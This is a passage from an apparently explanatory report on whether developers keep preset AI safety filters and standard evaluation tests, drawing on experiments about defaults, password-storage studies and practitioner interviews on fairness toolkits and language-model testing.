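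Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run each benchmark's code, with a limit of four hours for setup and repairs, and the team kept the better result. The code ran for 68% of the benchmarks, but for only 39% without changes. Chu and colleagues conclude that 61% of the repositories need changes, but that figure includes papers with no code to run. About half of the benchmarks with code ran as supplied.

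Repairs to benchmark code can make results hard to compare. Of 27 public repositories, 21 used OpenAI's software library, which changed substantially in version 1.0, and six of those had problems as a result. One of two researchers rewrote the code for the new version, while the other patched the old code to keep it working. Two teams that made different repairs like these could report scores for the same benchmark from different programs. A harness reduces this problem by giving everyone the same maintained copy of the code.

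Chu and colleagues measured influence mainly by citations per day. By this measure, the benchmark papers did about as well as the other papers, though their code was more popular on GitHub. Within the benchmark group, citations tended to rise with the prominence of a paper's best-known author, measured by h-index (the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each). The rank correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

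Papers with runnable code also had more citations than papers without accessible code, but the difference wasn't statistically significant if the code needed changes. The researchers measured code quality with automated checks of style and maintainability and found no significant correlation with citations. Prominent authors' code didn't score significantly better on these checks.

These findings fit the idea that researchers adopt tools that are convenient and come from familiar names, but they don't establish it. Prominent researchers may also design better benchmarks, and Chu and colleagues couldn't separate reputation from quality. People who publish working code may be more careful in other ways. A citation doesn't prove use, since a paper can cite a benchmark to criticise it.

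The study found no significant link between code quality and influence, but it could easily have missed a modest one. With only 27 repositories, a correlation has to be almost 0.4 to count as significant, even before the stricter standard that the team applied. More importantly, the study measured code quality, and well-written code can contain bad test questions, so the results don't show whether the most cited benchmarks are good tests of safety.

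It also didn't examine whether inclusion in a harness makes a benchmark more popular. That seems likely, given the advantage of runnable code, but testing it would require comparing a benchmark's use before and after inclusion. Product teams may also choose benchmarks differently from researchers who write papers.

### Testing what the tool includes

A small team has strong reasons to use built-in tests. They provide hundreds of questions and a marking rule that other people have checked, and the team can compare its results with published scores. If every team wrote its own version of MMLU, scores would still be as hard to compare as they were in 2023.

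But the furniture shop needs to know whether its chatbot explains the returns policy correctly, which MMLU doesn't test. A team that gets good scores on the available tests may feel that it has finished testing. This risk is plausible, but the contents of a harness don't show how many teams stop at that point.

For chatbots that look up documents, Microsoft suggests a bundle of checks, including one for whether the reply is grounded in those documents. This check could catch an invented returns policy, but it would pass a reply that accurately repeated an outdated one. Microsoft also advises companies to define measures for their own field, such as friendliness in marketing. Foundry's tool for creating custom evaluators is still an early release that Microsoft doesn't recommend for live products.

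Harnesses that make standard tests convenient also make custom tests fairly easy to set up. The sample multiple-choice task in EleutherAI's *Your First Task* takes nine lines of configuration. In Inspect, a developer can put questions and marking criteria in a spreadsheet and have a model judge the replies. Most of the work is collecting realistic questions and deciding what counts as a good answer.

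The shop could start with 50 questions from real customers. If a model answered 90% of them correctly, the standard error would be about 4 points, so the test couldn't reliably distinguish that model from one that would get 93%. But the test would probably reveal a chatbot that gives the wrong returns policy to one customer in four.

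## Experiments: do people and developers keep preset options?

Developers can change most of the filters, metrics and tests that platforms preset, so the influence of these presets depends on how many developers keep them. Experiments are good evidence on this because researchers randomly assign people to different presets, so any clear difference between the groups is probably due to the preset. But most of these experiments are about savings, donations or shopping, and the ones with software developers are about advertising and passwords, so applying the results to AI safety tools takes some guesswork.

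### How much a preset changes choices

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 results from experiments and field studies with 73,675 participants in total. Each result compared an opt-out version of a choice, where people got an option unless they declined it, with an opt-in version, where they got it only if they asked. On average, more people ended up with the option in the opt-out version (*d* = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

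The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If people are choosing how much to donate and donations in each group follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.68 means that the average person in the opt-out group gives more than about 75% of the people in the opt-in group. For yes-or-no choices, the average difference was about 27 percentage points. For example, if 40 out of 100 people would tick a box to get something, about 67 would keep it if the box were already ticked.

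Many people can change a preset even when the default effect is large. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) cites a study of a retirement plan in which 86% of new employees took part when enrolment was automatic and 50% did when they had to sign up. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 36 percentage points, but half of the employees who started outside the plan changed that preset by signing up.

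The measured effect of a preset also depends on what it is compared with. White and colleagues also describe an online experiment on organ donation. When donating was the preset, 82% of participants chose to donate, and when not donating was the preset, 42% did. When there was no preset and participants had to answer, 79% did. Nearly all of the difference between the two presets therefore came from the preset against donating. If developers behaved the same way, a platform that required every customer to choose a filter setting might get almost as much filtering as one that turned the filter on by default.

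Results varied widely. Of the 58 that Jachimowicz and colleagues combined, 46 were significantly positive, ten showed no significant effect and two were significantly negative. In one study on vaccinating boys against human papillomavirus, 75% of parents agreed when they had to opt in but only 52% when they had to opt out. Chance explained only about 2% of the variation between results. Presets had larger effects on consumer purchases and possibly smaller ones on environmental choices, but most of the variation remained unexplained. The average effect is therefore a poor predictor of a particular preset's effect.

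### Three explanations for keeping a preset

Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations from earlier research for why people keep presets. The first is endorsement, where people treat the preset as a recommendation from whoever designed the choice. This effect should be weaker when they distrust the designer. The second is ease, since keeping a preset takes less effort than changing it. The third is endowment, where people feel that they already have the preset option and judge the alternatives by what they would lose by giving it up.

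Few of the original studies had measured endorsement, endowment or ease, so two trained coders read each study and rated how strongly its design would trigger each one. A one-point higher rating was associated with an increase in *d* of 0.32 for endorsement and 0.31 for endowment. Ease had no measurable effect.

The surprising result for ease is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter. The coders guessed participants' reasons from descriptions of the experiments, and few of the experiments deliberately varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments and companies do vary how hard it is. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. The result for endowment is also uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a stricter method.

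White and colleagues tested a fourth factor, the time people have to decide. In their first experiment, 122 online workers earned a ten-cent bonus and chose whether to donate it to a children's cancer charity. Later experiments controlled the time available, sometimes allowing only two seconds. Across the experiments, presets had a clear effect on quick decisions and little or none on slower ones. Two earlier studies had found no effect of time, but their participants took at least about 20 seconds, which White and colleagues consider too long for a fair test.

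Presets could influence even a developer who spends months on a product, because the developer might spend only a few seconds on the filter setting or never open the settings page.

### The dispute over publication bias

Published studies may exaggerate the effect of presets, because journals tend to prefer positive results and researchers may never write up the others. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and estimated that eight studies with larger effects were missing. Adding estimates for these raised the average effect to 0.80, but the team advised caution because such checks are less reliable when results vary so much.

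The main dispute is about nudges in general, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave all the options available, such as reminders, labels or presets. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of nudges and found an average effect size (*d*) of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and cut the average to 0.04. They gave no separate figure for presets. For the group that includes presets, changes to the structure of a choice, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43, and the evidence didn't settle whether there was any average effect.

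Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero average depends on the correction methods' assumption that the true effects of nudges follow a bell curve. Most published effects are small and positive, and a few are large, so they look like the right half of a bell curve centred near zero. Under that assumption, the left half appears to be missing, which would mean that many nudges backfired and their results went unpublished. But the published data would also fit if few nudges backfire and most do very little.

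Replication Index used a method without this assumption and estimated that the positive effects average 0.37 after correction, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.60. This estimate is useful for judging whether past successes were real, but less useful for predicting the effect of a new preset, because nobody knows in advance that the effect will be positive.

Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a combined analysis of 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies, with results similar to those of the 2022 reanalysis. The average effect of nudges was small and positive before correction and indistinguishable from zero afterwards. The blog Data Colada argued against averaging such different nudges at all. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier's team agreed that the differences between studies are an important issue.

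This dispute weakens the case for using 0.68 to predict how many developers will keep a filter, but it gives less reason to doubt that presets work at all. An automatic setting applies even to people who ignore it, so we can learn little about it from a reminder that failed.

### How wording changed developers' choice of ads

Experiments with developers are more relevant to AI platforms. In *Deciding on Personalized Ads*, Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea (2021) studied the dashboards that advertising networks give to app developers. Personalised ads use data about a person's past behaviour, so a developer's choice about them affects the privacy of everyone who uses the app.

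The researchers recruited 400 people with experience of app development, 328 from a paid research platform and 72 through GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Participants imagined they had helped create a game and a personal finance app, and they set up ads for each using an invented tool called Acme Assistant. Everyone chose between personalised and non-personalised ads, with the options described in one of six randomly assigned ways.

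| What the description emphasised | Share choosing non-personalised ads |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the type of ad (control group) | 31% |
| Limits on data processing | 51% |
| A tag telling users which type of ad the app shows | 39% |
| User privacy | 69% |
| Revenue | 25% |
| Privacy for one option and revenue for the other | 45% |

Only the descriptions about privacy alone and about data processing had effects significantly different from the control group's. Tahaei and colleagues report that the privacy description made participants "11.06 times" more likely to choose non-personalised ads. That number is an odds ratio from a statistical model, but the share of participants making that choice only slightly more than doubled, from 31% to 69%.

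Participants' explanations suggest why the wording worked. In the control group, 13 of 66 people mentioned privacy as a reason for their choice, compared with 48 of 67 in the group whose options emphasised privacy. Emphasising revenue may have made little difference because developers were already thinking about it: 32 people in the control group mentioned it without any prompt.

The experiment shows that developers respond to how a platform describes a setting, at least in an imaginary project where they had no real income at stake. A platform might therefore influence developers by labelling a filter setting "users may see harmful replies" instead of "Off", even without changing the default. The experiment didn't test presets, because neither option was selected in advance.

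An earlier survey of 49 app developers, accompanied by ten interviews, looked at actual presets in advertising and found that developers largely kept the ones ad networks had set. This is closer to the situation on an AI platform than an experiment about donations, but nobody assigned the developers to different presets. Some may have wanted the revenue from personalised ads and would have chosen them anyway. The pooled experiments are therefore better evidence that presets can change what people choose.

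### A built-in security tool that nobody used unprompted

Password storage is a useful comparison for AI safety because customers rarely see this protection and may not ask for it. A secure website stores each password as a hash, a scrambled version that is hard to turn back into the original. If a site stores passwords in plain text instead, anyone who steals the database can read them.

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to build the registration feature for a social network. In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) extended the experiment to 40 students, including most of the original group. They asked half the students to store passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about the usability of programming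 tools.

Of the 20 students who were asked to store passwords securely, 14 tried and 12 succeeded. Of the 20 who were not asked, only two tried, and neither succeeded.

Half of each group used Spring, a programming framework with built-in functions for secure password storage. The other half used JavaServer Faces (JSF), where they had to write the code themselves or find a library. Among students asked for security, seven of ten succeeded with Spring and five of ten with JSF, a difference that could easily be chance. Among students who tried to store passwords securely, those using Spring all scored 6 out of 7 for security, while those using JSF scored between 2 and 6. The built-in functions may have helped people avoid mistakes, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either after correction for the number of tests.

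Without the request, no student stored passwords securely with either framework. The built-in functions were available, but students had to know that they needed them. Eight of these 20 students later said they hadn't known that hashing was important. Others said they had prioritized getting the feature to work or that security wasn't part of the task.

These studies tested an opt-in tool, not a preset. The researchers looked for a framework that stored passwords securely by default and didn't find one. They suspected the reason was technical, because a framework can't easily stop a developer from saving ordinary text in a database. An AI platform, however, can filter prompts and replies without any work by the developer, because they already pass through its servers.

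The results suggest that a team may not use opt-in AI tools such as Amazon Bedrock's guardrails, even if they work well, when nobody asks for them. But students in a laboratory have little reason to protect imaginary users, and some of them said so. Developers at a company with real customers might remember security more often, especially if someone's job is to ask about it.

The experiment also gives a reason to be careful with surveys. Of the students who received the security request, 14 believed they had stored passwords securely, and nine of those said they would have done so without being asked. The behaviour of the students who were not asked suggests that most of those nine were wrong.

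### When an AI assistant writes the code

Developers now often ask an AI assistant for code instead of searching for an example. An assistant that added secure storage without being asked could solve the problem in the password studies. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with 21 students and 80 freelance developers. Participants could choose their own assistants, and most who used one chose ChatGPT.

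The researchers randomly assigned the freelancers to four sets of instructions. The table shows their first submissions, with security scores from 0 to 7.

| Instruction | Stored passwords in plain text | Average security score |
|---|---|---|
| None about AI or security | 15 of 20 | 1.3 |
| Use an AI tool | 17 of 20 | 0.3 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 | 4.0 |
| Use an AI tool and store passwords securely | 6 of 20 | 3.3 |

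Asking people for security made a large difference, whether or not they were also told to use AI. The instruction to use AI had no clear effect on security by itself, since a difference of three people in a group of 20 could be chance.

Some people ignored the instruction to use AI. Of the 15 who followed it and had no other instruction, 12 submitted plain text. Of the 13 who used AI after receiving both instructions, none did. The assistants could evidently provide secure code, but developers usually got it only when they were thinking about security.

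In the group that received both instructions, six of the seven people who didn't use AI submitted plain text. Participants chose whether to use AI, and those who ignored one instruction may have been more likely to ignore the other, so this result doesn't show that AI made the others' submissions more secure.

Screen recordings show that some students did not use the secure method ChatGPT suggested. One student asked about checking passwords, and ChatGPT recommended BCrypt, a standard hashing method, along with other code. The student copied the other suggestions but left out BCrypt. Two students in the group with both instructions got the same recommendation but had trouble installing the software. They asked for something simpler, and ChatGPT gave them a less secure method. In these cases, a little extra effort was enough to change the outcome, which supports the explanation based on ease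 more than the coders' ratings did.

Security improved when the researchers asked for it later. They asked the 41 freelancers who had submitted plain text to store it securely, and 35 sent a new version. Among those who had received no instructions at first, the average score rose from 1.3 to 5.2. A reminder after the product works may therefore have much of the effect of a reminder at the start, provided it comes before people start using the product.

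The researchers collected this data in 2023 and 2024, when assistants were much less capable. A current coding agent can write the whole feature and might hash the passwords without being asked. Its usual behavior would then act as the default, even though no platform had preset anything.

The same could happen with AI safety settings. If an agent writes the code that calls a recent Gemini model and leaves out the safety settings, the adjustable filters stay off. If it copies an example that turns them on, the developer gets those filters, perhaps without thinking about it. The password experiment suggests that a developer who wants a particular setting should ask for it explicitly.

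### Why a developer might keep a content filter

Endorsement probably matters for AI filters, because many developers know less about moderation than the company that built the filter. A small team could reasonably assume that Microsoft chose its medium threshold after testing it on many products. Google's reasons for setting its filters to Off by default could likewise persuade developers to leave them off. Either default should influence a team less if the team thinks the platform chose it to protect its own reputation or avoid complaints.

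The effort needed to change a default should also affect whether developers keep it, and that effort varies by platform. On the Gemini API, a developer can change a filter with a few lines of code. If nearly all small Azure customers keep their harm filters, Microsoft's approval rule could explain that even if developers had no psychological tendency to keep defaults.

Endowment seems less important for a new product, since the developer has no earlier setting to lose. It could matter more for a product that already has a filter. A manager who might never have thought of adding the filter may still hesitate to remove it, because anyone who removes it could get the blame if something goes wrong.

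None of these explanations quite fits a developer who doesn't know that the setting exists. In most of the donation and savings experiments, people saw a question and decided how to answer it, but a developer on an AI platform may never see one. The password studies are a better guide here. They suggest that people can leave a setting in place through inattention, even when they have no preference for it.

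### Why a working filter is different from a savings plan

Developers notice a filter every time it blocks something. Employees whose employer enrols them in a savings plan may notice slightly lower pay each month, but nothing stops working. When a filter blocks a legitimate message, the chatbot fails in front of a customer, and the developer has a reason to look for the setting. The developers who complained on Microsoft's forum about lost phone numbers and needless refusals were looking for that setting.

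Developers should therefore be less likely to keep presets that block too much than presets that block too little. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, the filter wrongly blocks about 100, while only ten are harmful, and the model may refuse most of those anyway. A developer with the filter might get complaints within a day, while one without it might get none for months. If so, experiments on savings plans may overestimate how long developers keep a strict filter, but they could be a better guide to how long developers leave a filter off.

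Whether this prediction holds depends on the product. A chatbot for a furniture shop may get so few messages about violence that its filter almost never blocks anything, so the developer has no reason to change it. A company that publishes crime fiction would probably notice the filter in its first week. Some developers won't realize that the filter caused a message to fail.

Many people may also be involved in the decision. A developer might want to remove a filter to make the product faster, while the legal team insists on keeping it. In most default experiments, participants decide alone, and usually for themselves.

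### An experiment on AI safety presets

Experiments with AI practitioners are scarce, and none of those described here randomly assigned developers to different AI safety presets. A platform could do this by randomly dividing new projects into three groups. The filter would start on at medium in the first group and off in the second, while developers in the third would have to choose a setting before first calling the model.

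After three months, the platform would count how many projects in each group had a filter running. A difference between the first two groups would show that the preset affects real products. The third group would show what developers choose when they have to think about it. The organ donation experiment suggests that this result may be close to the result under one preset and far from the result under the other.

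The platform would also need to record how often each filter blocked something and when developers changed their settings. If changes came soon after blocked messages, that would support the idea that developers loosen strict presets after seeing a filter make mistakes. The group without a filter raises an ethical problem because its users could see harmful replies that a filter would have stopped. For recent Gemini models, though, Off is already the default, so Google could run the test by turning filters on for some new projects and asking others to choose.

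## Interviews, surveys and code: how practitioners use the tools

Most research on how practitioners use safety and fairness tools relies on asking them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build or manage AI products at companies. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 used surveys. Only two ran controlled experiments, and three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people work and ask them about it.

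Interviews are good evidence of why people use or ignore a tool, and they can reveal problems a researcher wouldn't have thought to put in a survey. They are weak evidence of how common those problems are, because the samples are small and consist of volunteers. People may also describe their work as more careful than it is, as some students probably did in the password experiments.

The review covers papers published up to August 2025. Most concern older kinds of AI, such as models that score loan applicants, and relatively few focus on generative AI, which produces text or images. Researchers therefore know more about how people use fairness toolkits than how they use content filters.

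Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company sells such tools, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. That is a reason to be careful with their favorable findings about tools, although much of what they report is unflattering.

### Wider use and a poor fit

In studies before 2022, practitioners often knew little about toolkits such as Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and some had never heard of them. Many participants in studies since 2023 were already using toolkits, sometimes to audit their companies' products, and they liked not having to write everything from scratch.

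This is probably a real change, but Deng and colleagues' review can't show how large it is. The studies recruited different people, and companies have created more specialist jobs in responsible AI, so a researcher looking for interviewees in 2024 was more likely to find someone whose job included fairness testing. One of the reviewed studies covered the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. By 2023 they thought the industry was taking AI ethics more seriously, but this is evidence about attitudes rather than tool use.

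More than 100 of the papers report that tools, policies or guidelines were too general for the specific product. A team with a chatbot, for example, may want to know whether it invents facts, manipulates users emotionally or uses the wrong tone over a whole conversation, but standard fairness libraries mostly don't test for these problems. Practitioners in healthcare wanted tools that took account of clinical guidelines, and those in finance had to work within limits on collecting demographic data. Most toolkits examine a model's outputs, so they help little with earlier decisions, such as which data to use and how to label it.

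Toolmakers can respond by building more specific tools, and 19 of the papers propose such tools. One of them, Farsight, came out of work with ten practitioners and helps people identify possible harms while prototyping. But tailoring takes time, and a cloud platform sells the same tools to customers in every industry.

Renting a model also makes it harder to check for bias. The provider may need to know which users belong to which group, and only the customer may have that information. The customer may know little about how the provider built the model.

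Start-ups have more trouble than large companies finding time for this work. In a 2021 study, practitioners at small firms agreed that they should check their models for bias, but the pressure to survive made it hard to do. A small team seems unlikely to set up an opt-in tool, which is an argument for turning protection on by default. But it may also have nobody who would notice if the default suited its product poorly.

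More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI less priority than other development work. A paper counts whether one participant mentioned the problem or all of them did, and researchers often ask directly about obstacles, so this count doesn't show what share of companies have the problem.

### Watching people try a fairness toolkit

Early studies of fairness toolkits mostly asked people for their opinions. In 2021, Richardson and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners to draw up criteria for judging toolkits. They gave the practitioners a simulated scenario and showed them toolkit results the researchers had prepared. Practitioners in this study and several others often didn't understand the differences between bias metrics, such as disparate impact and equal opportunity. Because the participants only read results, the study couldn't show how they would use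 a toolkit themselves.

*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which researchers watched practitioners use a fairness toolkit. They looked for people who had met fairness problems at work but had never used one. Of the 41 people who responded, 11 completed the study. Wesley Deng led both this study and the 2026 review.

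Each participant first spent 30 to 60 minutes building a model to predict how well students at Portuguese schools would do, so that teachers could decide who needed extra tutoring. In an hour-long session, they then explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 and chose one to try on their model, thinking aloud as they worked.

Nine of the eleven assumed that sex was sensitive information, and seven of those nine tried to make their model fair by removing or ignoring such information. This often doesn't work, because other data can stand in for what is missing. If boys and girls tended to choose different courses, for example, a model could still treat them differently based on their courses. None of the seven considered this possibility.

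When writing code, most participants copied examples from tutorials or documentation. Only one tried to think through the implications of choosing a particular metric or sensitive feature. Developers often copy examples when they learn new software, but a fairness example uses a metric and groups that someone chose for different data.

The researchers also ran an online survey. Of the 71 people who started it, 56 completed at least one section and 21 reached the end. When asked why they might explore a toolkit, 32 of 39 respondents chose learning about fairness concepts. A toolkit's documentation may be the only fairness training some developers get, so a questionable pass mark in a tutorial could do more harm than the toolkit's makers expect.

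### Did toolkits turn fairness into a checkbox?

Critics worry that a toolkit encourages developers to run a few metrics and then stop looking for problems. A 2023 study of 30 practitioners by Balayn and colleagues gives this some support. According to the 2026 review, which Balayn co-wrote, many participants applied every metric a toolkit offered without understanding what each one meant, then used the ones they had picked to argue that the model was fair. The same hiring decisions can pass one metric and fail another, so a developer who runs enough metrics will probably find one that the decisions pass.

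Deng and colleagues' 2022 study shows more directly what a toolkit can change, because participants had built a model before they opened a toolkit. Seven had set out to predict a number, such as a student's grade. Both toolkits had better support for sorting people into categories, and five of the seven changed their task to fit. One did so because it would be easier to follow Fairlearn's example. Only two participants objected to choosing a type of model to suit the toolkit.

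That change could affect who gets help. With predicted grades, a teacher can see that one student is slightly behind and another is far behind. A model that predicts only "pass" or "fail" puts both students in the same group.

The toolkits don't seem to be responsible for the other common mistake, removing sex from the data, because participants tended to do this during data preparation, before a toolkit could have suggested anything. What they looked for also depended on their own experience. A former teacher worried about the parents' jobs, because teachers may expect more of students whose parents are well educated. The one participant who thought through the choice of metric had studied sociology, while most of the others whose backgrounds are known had studied computing. However, this is only one person, who had also removed sensitive information.

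Employers also influenced how practitioners used the tools. In the survey, only five of 31 respondents said their organisation had a defined process for fairness. Stakeholder demand was important to 22 of 24 respondents in deciding whether to test at all, and 14 of 24 said they would look for the fastest available solution.

The checkbox criticism is partly right. Toolkits narrowed how some people framed the problem, but people would probably have missed many of the same things without one. A team with little time or training could turn almost any tool into a checkbox, and practitioners in several of the reviewed studies feared that their own documentation had become one. Deng and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, that toolkits warn users who are about to make a common mistake. Such a warning might have helped the seven people who removed sensitive information.

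The study had only 11 participants, too few to show how common any of this is. They were also new to the toolkits and had limited time. Experienced users might rely less on the examples, or might have copied them years ago and not reviewed them since.

### How teams test language-model products

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Their employers ranged from start-ups with fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies, and most of them built products on models that they reached through an API. They are therefore much like the customers of a cloud AI platform.

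Twelve of the participants began with "vibe checks", in which they tried some prompts and judged informally whether the replies seemed right. Seventeen collected feedback from users, and 15 worked with experts, such as lawyers who checked legal answers. Thirteen had tried some automated testing, but only three were using another model as a judge. Several looked at public leaderboards when choosing a model, but none ran a full benchmark suite on their product. One participant described such benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for this purpose.

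These practitioners mostly relied on their own judgment, so they don't fit the worry that teams will run the tests in a harness and then stop. Relying on judgment has a different weakness, because the result depends on who is judging. One team's developers hadn't noticed anything wrong with their chatbot, but a young Black woman they showed it to found it patronising.

van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary response to unpredictable models and that researchers should help teams do them more systematically instead of trying to replace them. One participant, who was building a creative writing assistant, already did something like this. She ran the same prompts for different characters, read the replies aloud and gave each one a mark in a spreadsheet.

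The argument for vibe checks is plausible for qualities such as tone or humour, which are hard to score automatically. But the interviews show only that practitioners rely on these checks, and nobody tested whether the checks catch the faults that matter. A developer who tries 20 prompts has about a 2% chance of seeing a fault that affects one conversation in a thousand.

Large companies with their own testing tools have similar problems. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 people at Microsoft who were adding language models to products. They then emailed a survey to 12,878 employees there and received 332 responses, 182 of which covered work on language models. The table lists some of the problems and how many respondents reported each.

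| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Testing relies on manual work | 76.6% |
| Tests that use a language model are unreliable | 65.6% |
| Results before release don't match results in live use | 49.7% |
| The choice of metrics is ad hoc | 46.5% |
| The team has no proper evaluation method, or an inconsistent one | 36.3% |
| The team uses common metrics without considering whether they fit | 31.2% |

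van der Maden and colleagues cite the first figure as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing. In the original table, however, it appears beside a list of challenges, so it is probably the share of people who reported this one.

The last row comes closest to measuring how often people accept a standard test without question. Almost a third of respondents recognised this problem, but more struggled with manual work and with automated judges they couldn't trust. This suggests that ready-made metrics aren't the main difficulty for most of these teams.

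Nahar and colleagues also found that Microsoft teams had broadly adopted "extensive guardrails". This is one of the few findings on how practitioners use protections around language models, but it is hard to apply to default settings. Developers use the word "guardrails" for many kinds of protection, and the finding doesn't show how many teams relied on Microsoft's preset filters or kept them at the medium threshold.

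Fewer than 3% of recipients answered the survey. The researchers expected a low rate because they had emailed anyone who had contributed to a code repository that used a language model, including people who hadn't worked on the language model part. Even so, people with strong views about testing may have been more likely to reply. Four of the six authors worked at Microsoft Research. Microsoft's developers can get help from colleagues who build the tools, so outside customers may find the same tools harder to use.

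### Why public tests of bias go unused

Specialists also have trouble finding suitable tests. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners between June and August 2024 for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025). A representational harm occurs when a system demeans a social group, shows it in a worse light than others or leaves it out. A story-writing tool would cause this kind of harm if it made every thief a member of the same ethnic group.

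The participants knew about public tools such as Llama Guard and StereoSet, a benchmark for stereotypes, but no more than one or two of them used any one tool. Five said they couldn't use any public tool or dataset because of doubts about its usefulness.

All twelve had rejected tests that didn't suit their product. One worked on a system for offices and needed tests based on situations at work, not on general chat. Another pointed out that a ready-made list of racial stereotypes might have little to do with the stereotypes a particular system produces. Many wrote their own tests from private data. These tests may fit better, but outsiders can't check them or compare the results with anyone else's.

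Several participants also distrusted the data. One examined a public dataset for measuring gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many examples merely contained words about gender. Half of the participants were uncomfortable using public datasets because the questions might have been in a model's training data. lm-eval's check for this is off by default.

Participants paid much less attention to whether repeating a test would give similar results. Harvey and colleagues suggest that participants had usually rejected a test for other reasons before this question came up. The gap is still important, as the dispute over MMLU scores showed.

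These interviews are evidence against the simplest version of the lock-in argument, that people use whatever tool is available. The participants looked at the available tools and rejected most of them. But measuring harm was part of their job, and a developer without that experience is probably less likely to read a benchmark's examples and notice that they make no sense.

Six of the seven authors worked at Microsoft Research, and the seventh did the study as an intern there. Few of the people they approached agreed to take part, and the researchers warn that their interviews can't show how common these obstacles are among practitioners generally.

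### From a low score to a fix

Even a team with a suitable test may not know what to do with the result. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, and 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. The researchers call this the results-actionability gap.

One cause is that a single score can have many explanations. Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot invents a 60-day returns period and gets a low score for groundedness, which measures whether a reply is supported by the company's documents. The search step may have failed to find the returns policy, or it may have found the right document but passed the wrong paragraph to the model. The shop's instructions may lead the model to answer even when it has no information, or the model may have ignored the correct paragraph. Each fault needs a different repair, and the developer can't tell from the score which one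 to make.

The other cause is vague feedback. The team with the patronising chatbot believed the complaint but didn't know whether to change the chatbot's instructions, shorten its replies or redesign the whole conversation.

Teams sometimes use a measure without deciding what a bad result would mean. One practitioner described her team's use of groundedness scores as "collecting data without a plan". The team had chosen groundedness partly because it was the measure colleagues objected to least. When she asked what they would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer she got was that they would watch for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score was a reason to withdraw the product.

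The problem can be worse when testers report an issue late in development. Another participant said that the company may then release the product anyway and promise to deal with the issue afterwards, which leaves the team "stuck with known issues that nobody's ever going to invest in".

How hard a harm is to fix can also affect whether anyone measures it. Some of the practitioners Harvey and colleagues interviewed gave low priority to harms they had no clear way to reduce. That is a reasonable use of limited time, but testing only for problems the team can fix makes its product look safer than it is.

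One of those practitioners also asked of a bias score, "when will this number become problematic?" A preset pass mark gives the team an immediate answer, which probably explains part of its appeal. The platform provider sets the mark without knowing the product, but the team at least has something to act on.

Content filters largely avoid this gap because they block a reply automatically, and nobody has to find out why the model wrote it. This makes them useful to teams that lack the time to investigate. But the underlying fault can remain in the product, and the filter then has to catch every bad reply it causes.

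van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning for failure before testing begins. For each part of a product, a team would write down the most likely fault, how to detect it and what to adjust if it happens. The team would then change one thing at a time and record the effect. This advice comes from practices that worked for some participants, and the researchers didn't test it. A team would also need to repeat its tests after each change, because the model's replies vary even when nothing else does.

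### Who thinks the testing is their job

Product managers decide much of what a team works on, so their habits affect whether anyone uses an opt-in tool. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management about how they use generative AI responsibly. Of the survey respondents, 46.9% had taken steps to protect data privacy, 30.0% had done fairness or bias testing, and 14.2% had done adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. About a fifth had taken none of the actions listed in the survey.

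These figures don't show that 70% of AI products go without bias testing, because people could take part if they used generative AI in their everyday work, even if they weren't building anything with it. A manager who uses a chatbot to write emails has little reason to test it with hostile prompts. Respondents may also have left out tests their colleagues ran.

The interviews suggest that trust in colleagues can be a problem. Some managers, mostly at larger companies, assumed that another team had dealt with safety. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". A developer could similarly assume that a cloud platform's filters are on, which would be risky if they are off by default. Smith and colleagues didn't ask about that assumption.

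Respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI were more likely to report each practice in the survey, after adjusting for company size and industry. The difference was largest for adversarial testing, which the researchers describe as more than 14 times as likely. That figure is an odds ratio (14.44), so the shares of people who did adversarial testing differ by a smaller factor. For example, if 5% of people without a policy did it, about 43% of people with a policy would have done it.

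The survey can't show that policies cause testing, because a company that cares about safety may both write a policy and pay for tests. Still, the result fits the password experiments, in which developers were much more likely to protect passwords when asked to.

### Reported use and use in public code

In *From Expectation to Habit*, Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) studied why software practitioners adopt fairness toolkits. They recruited people with programming knowledge through Prolific, a paid research platform, and analysed 181 responses to a standard questionnaire about adopting technology.

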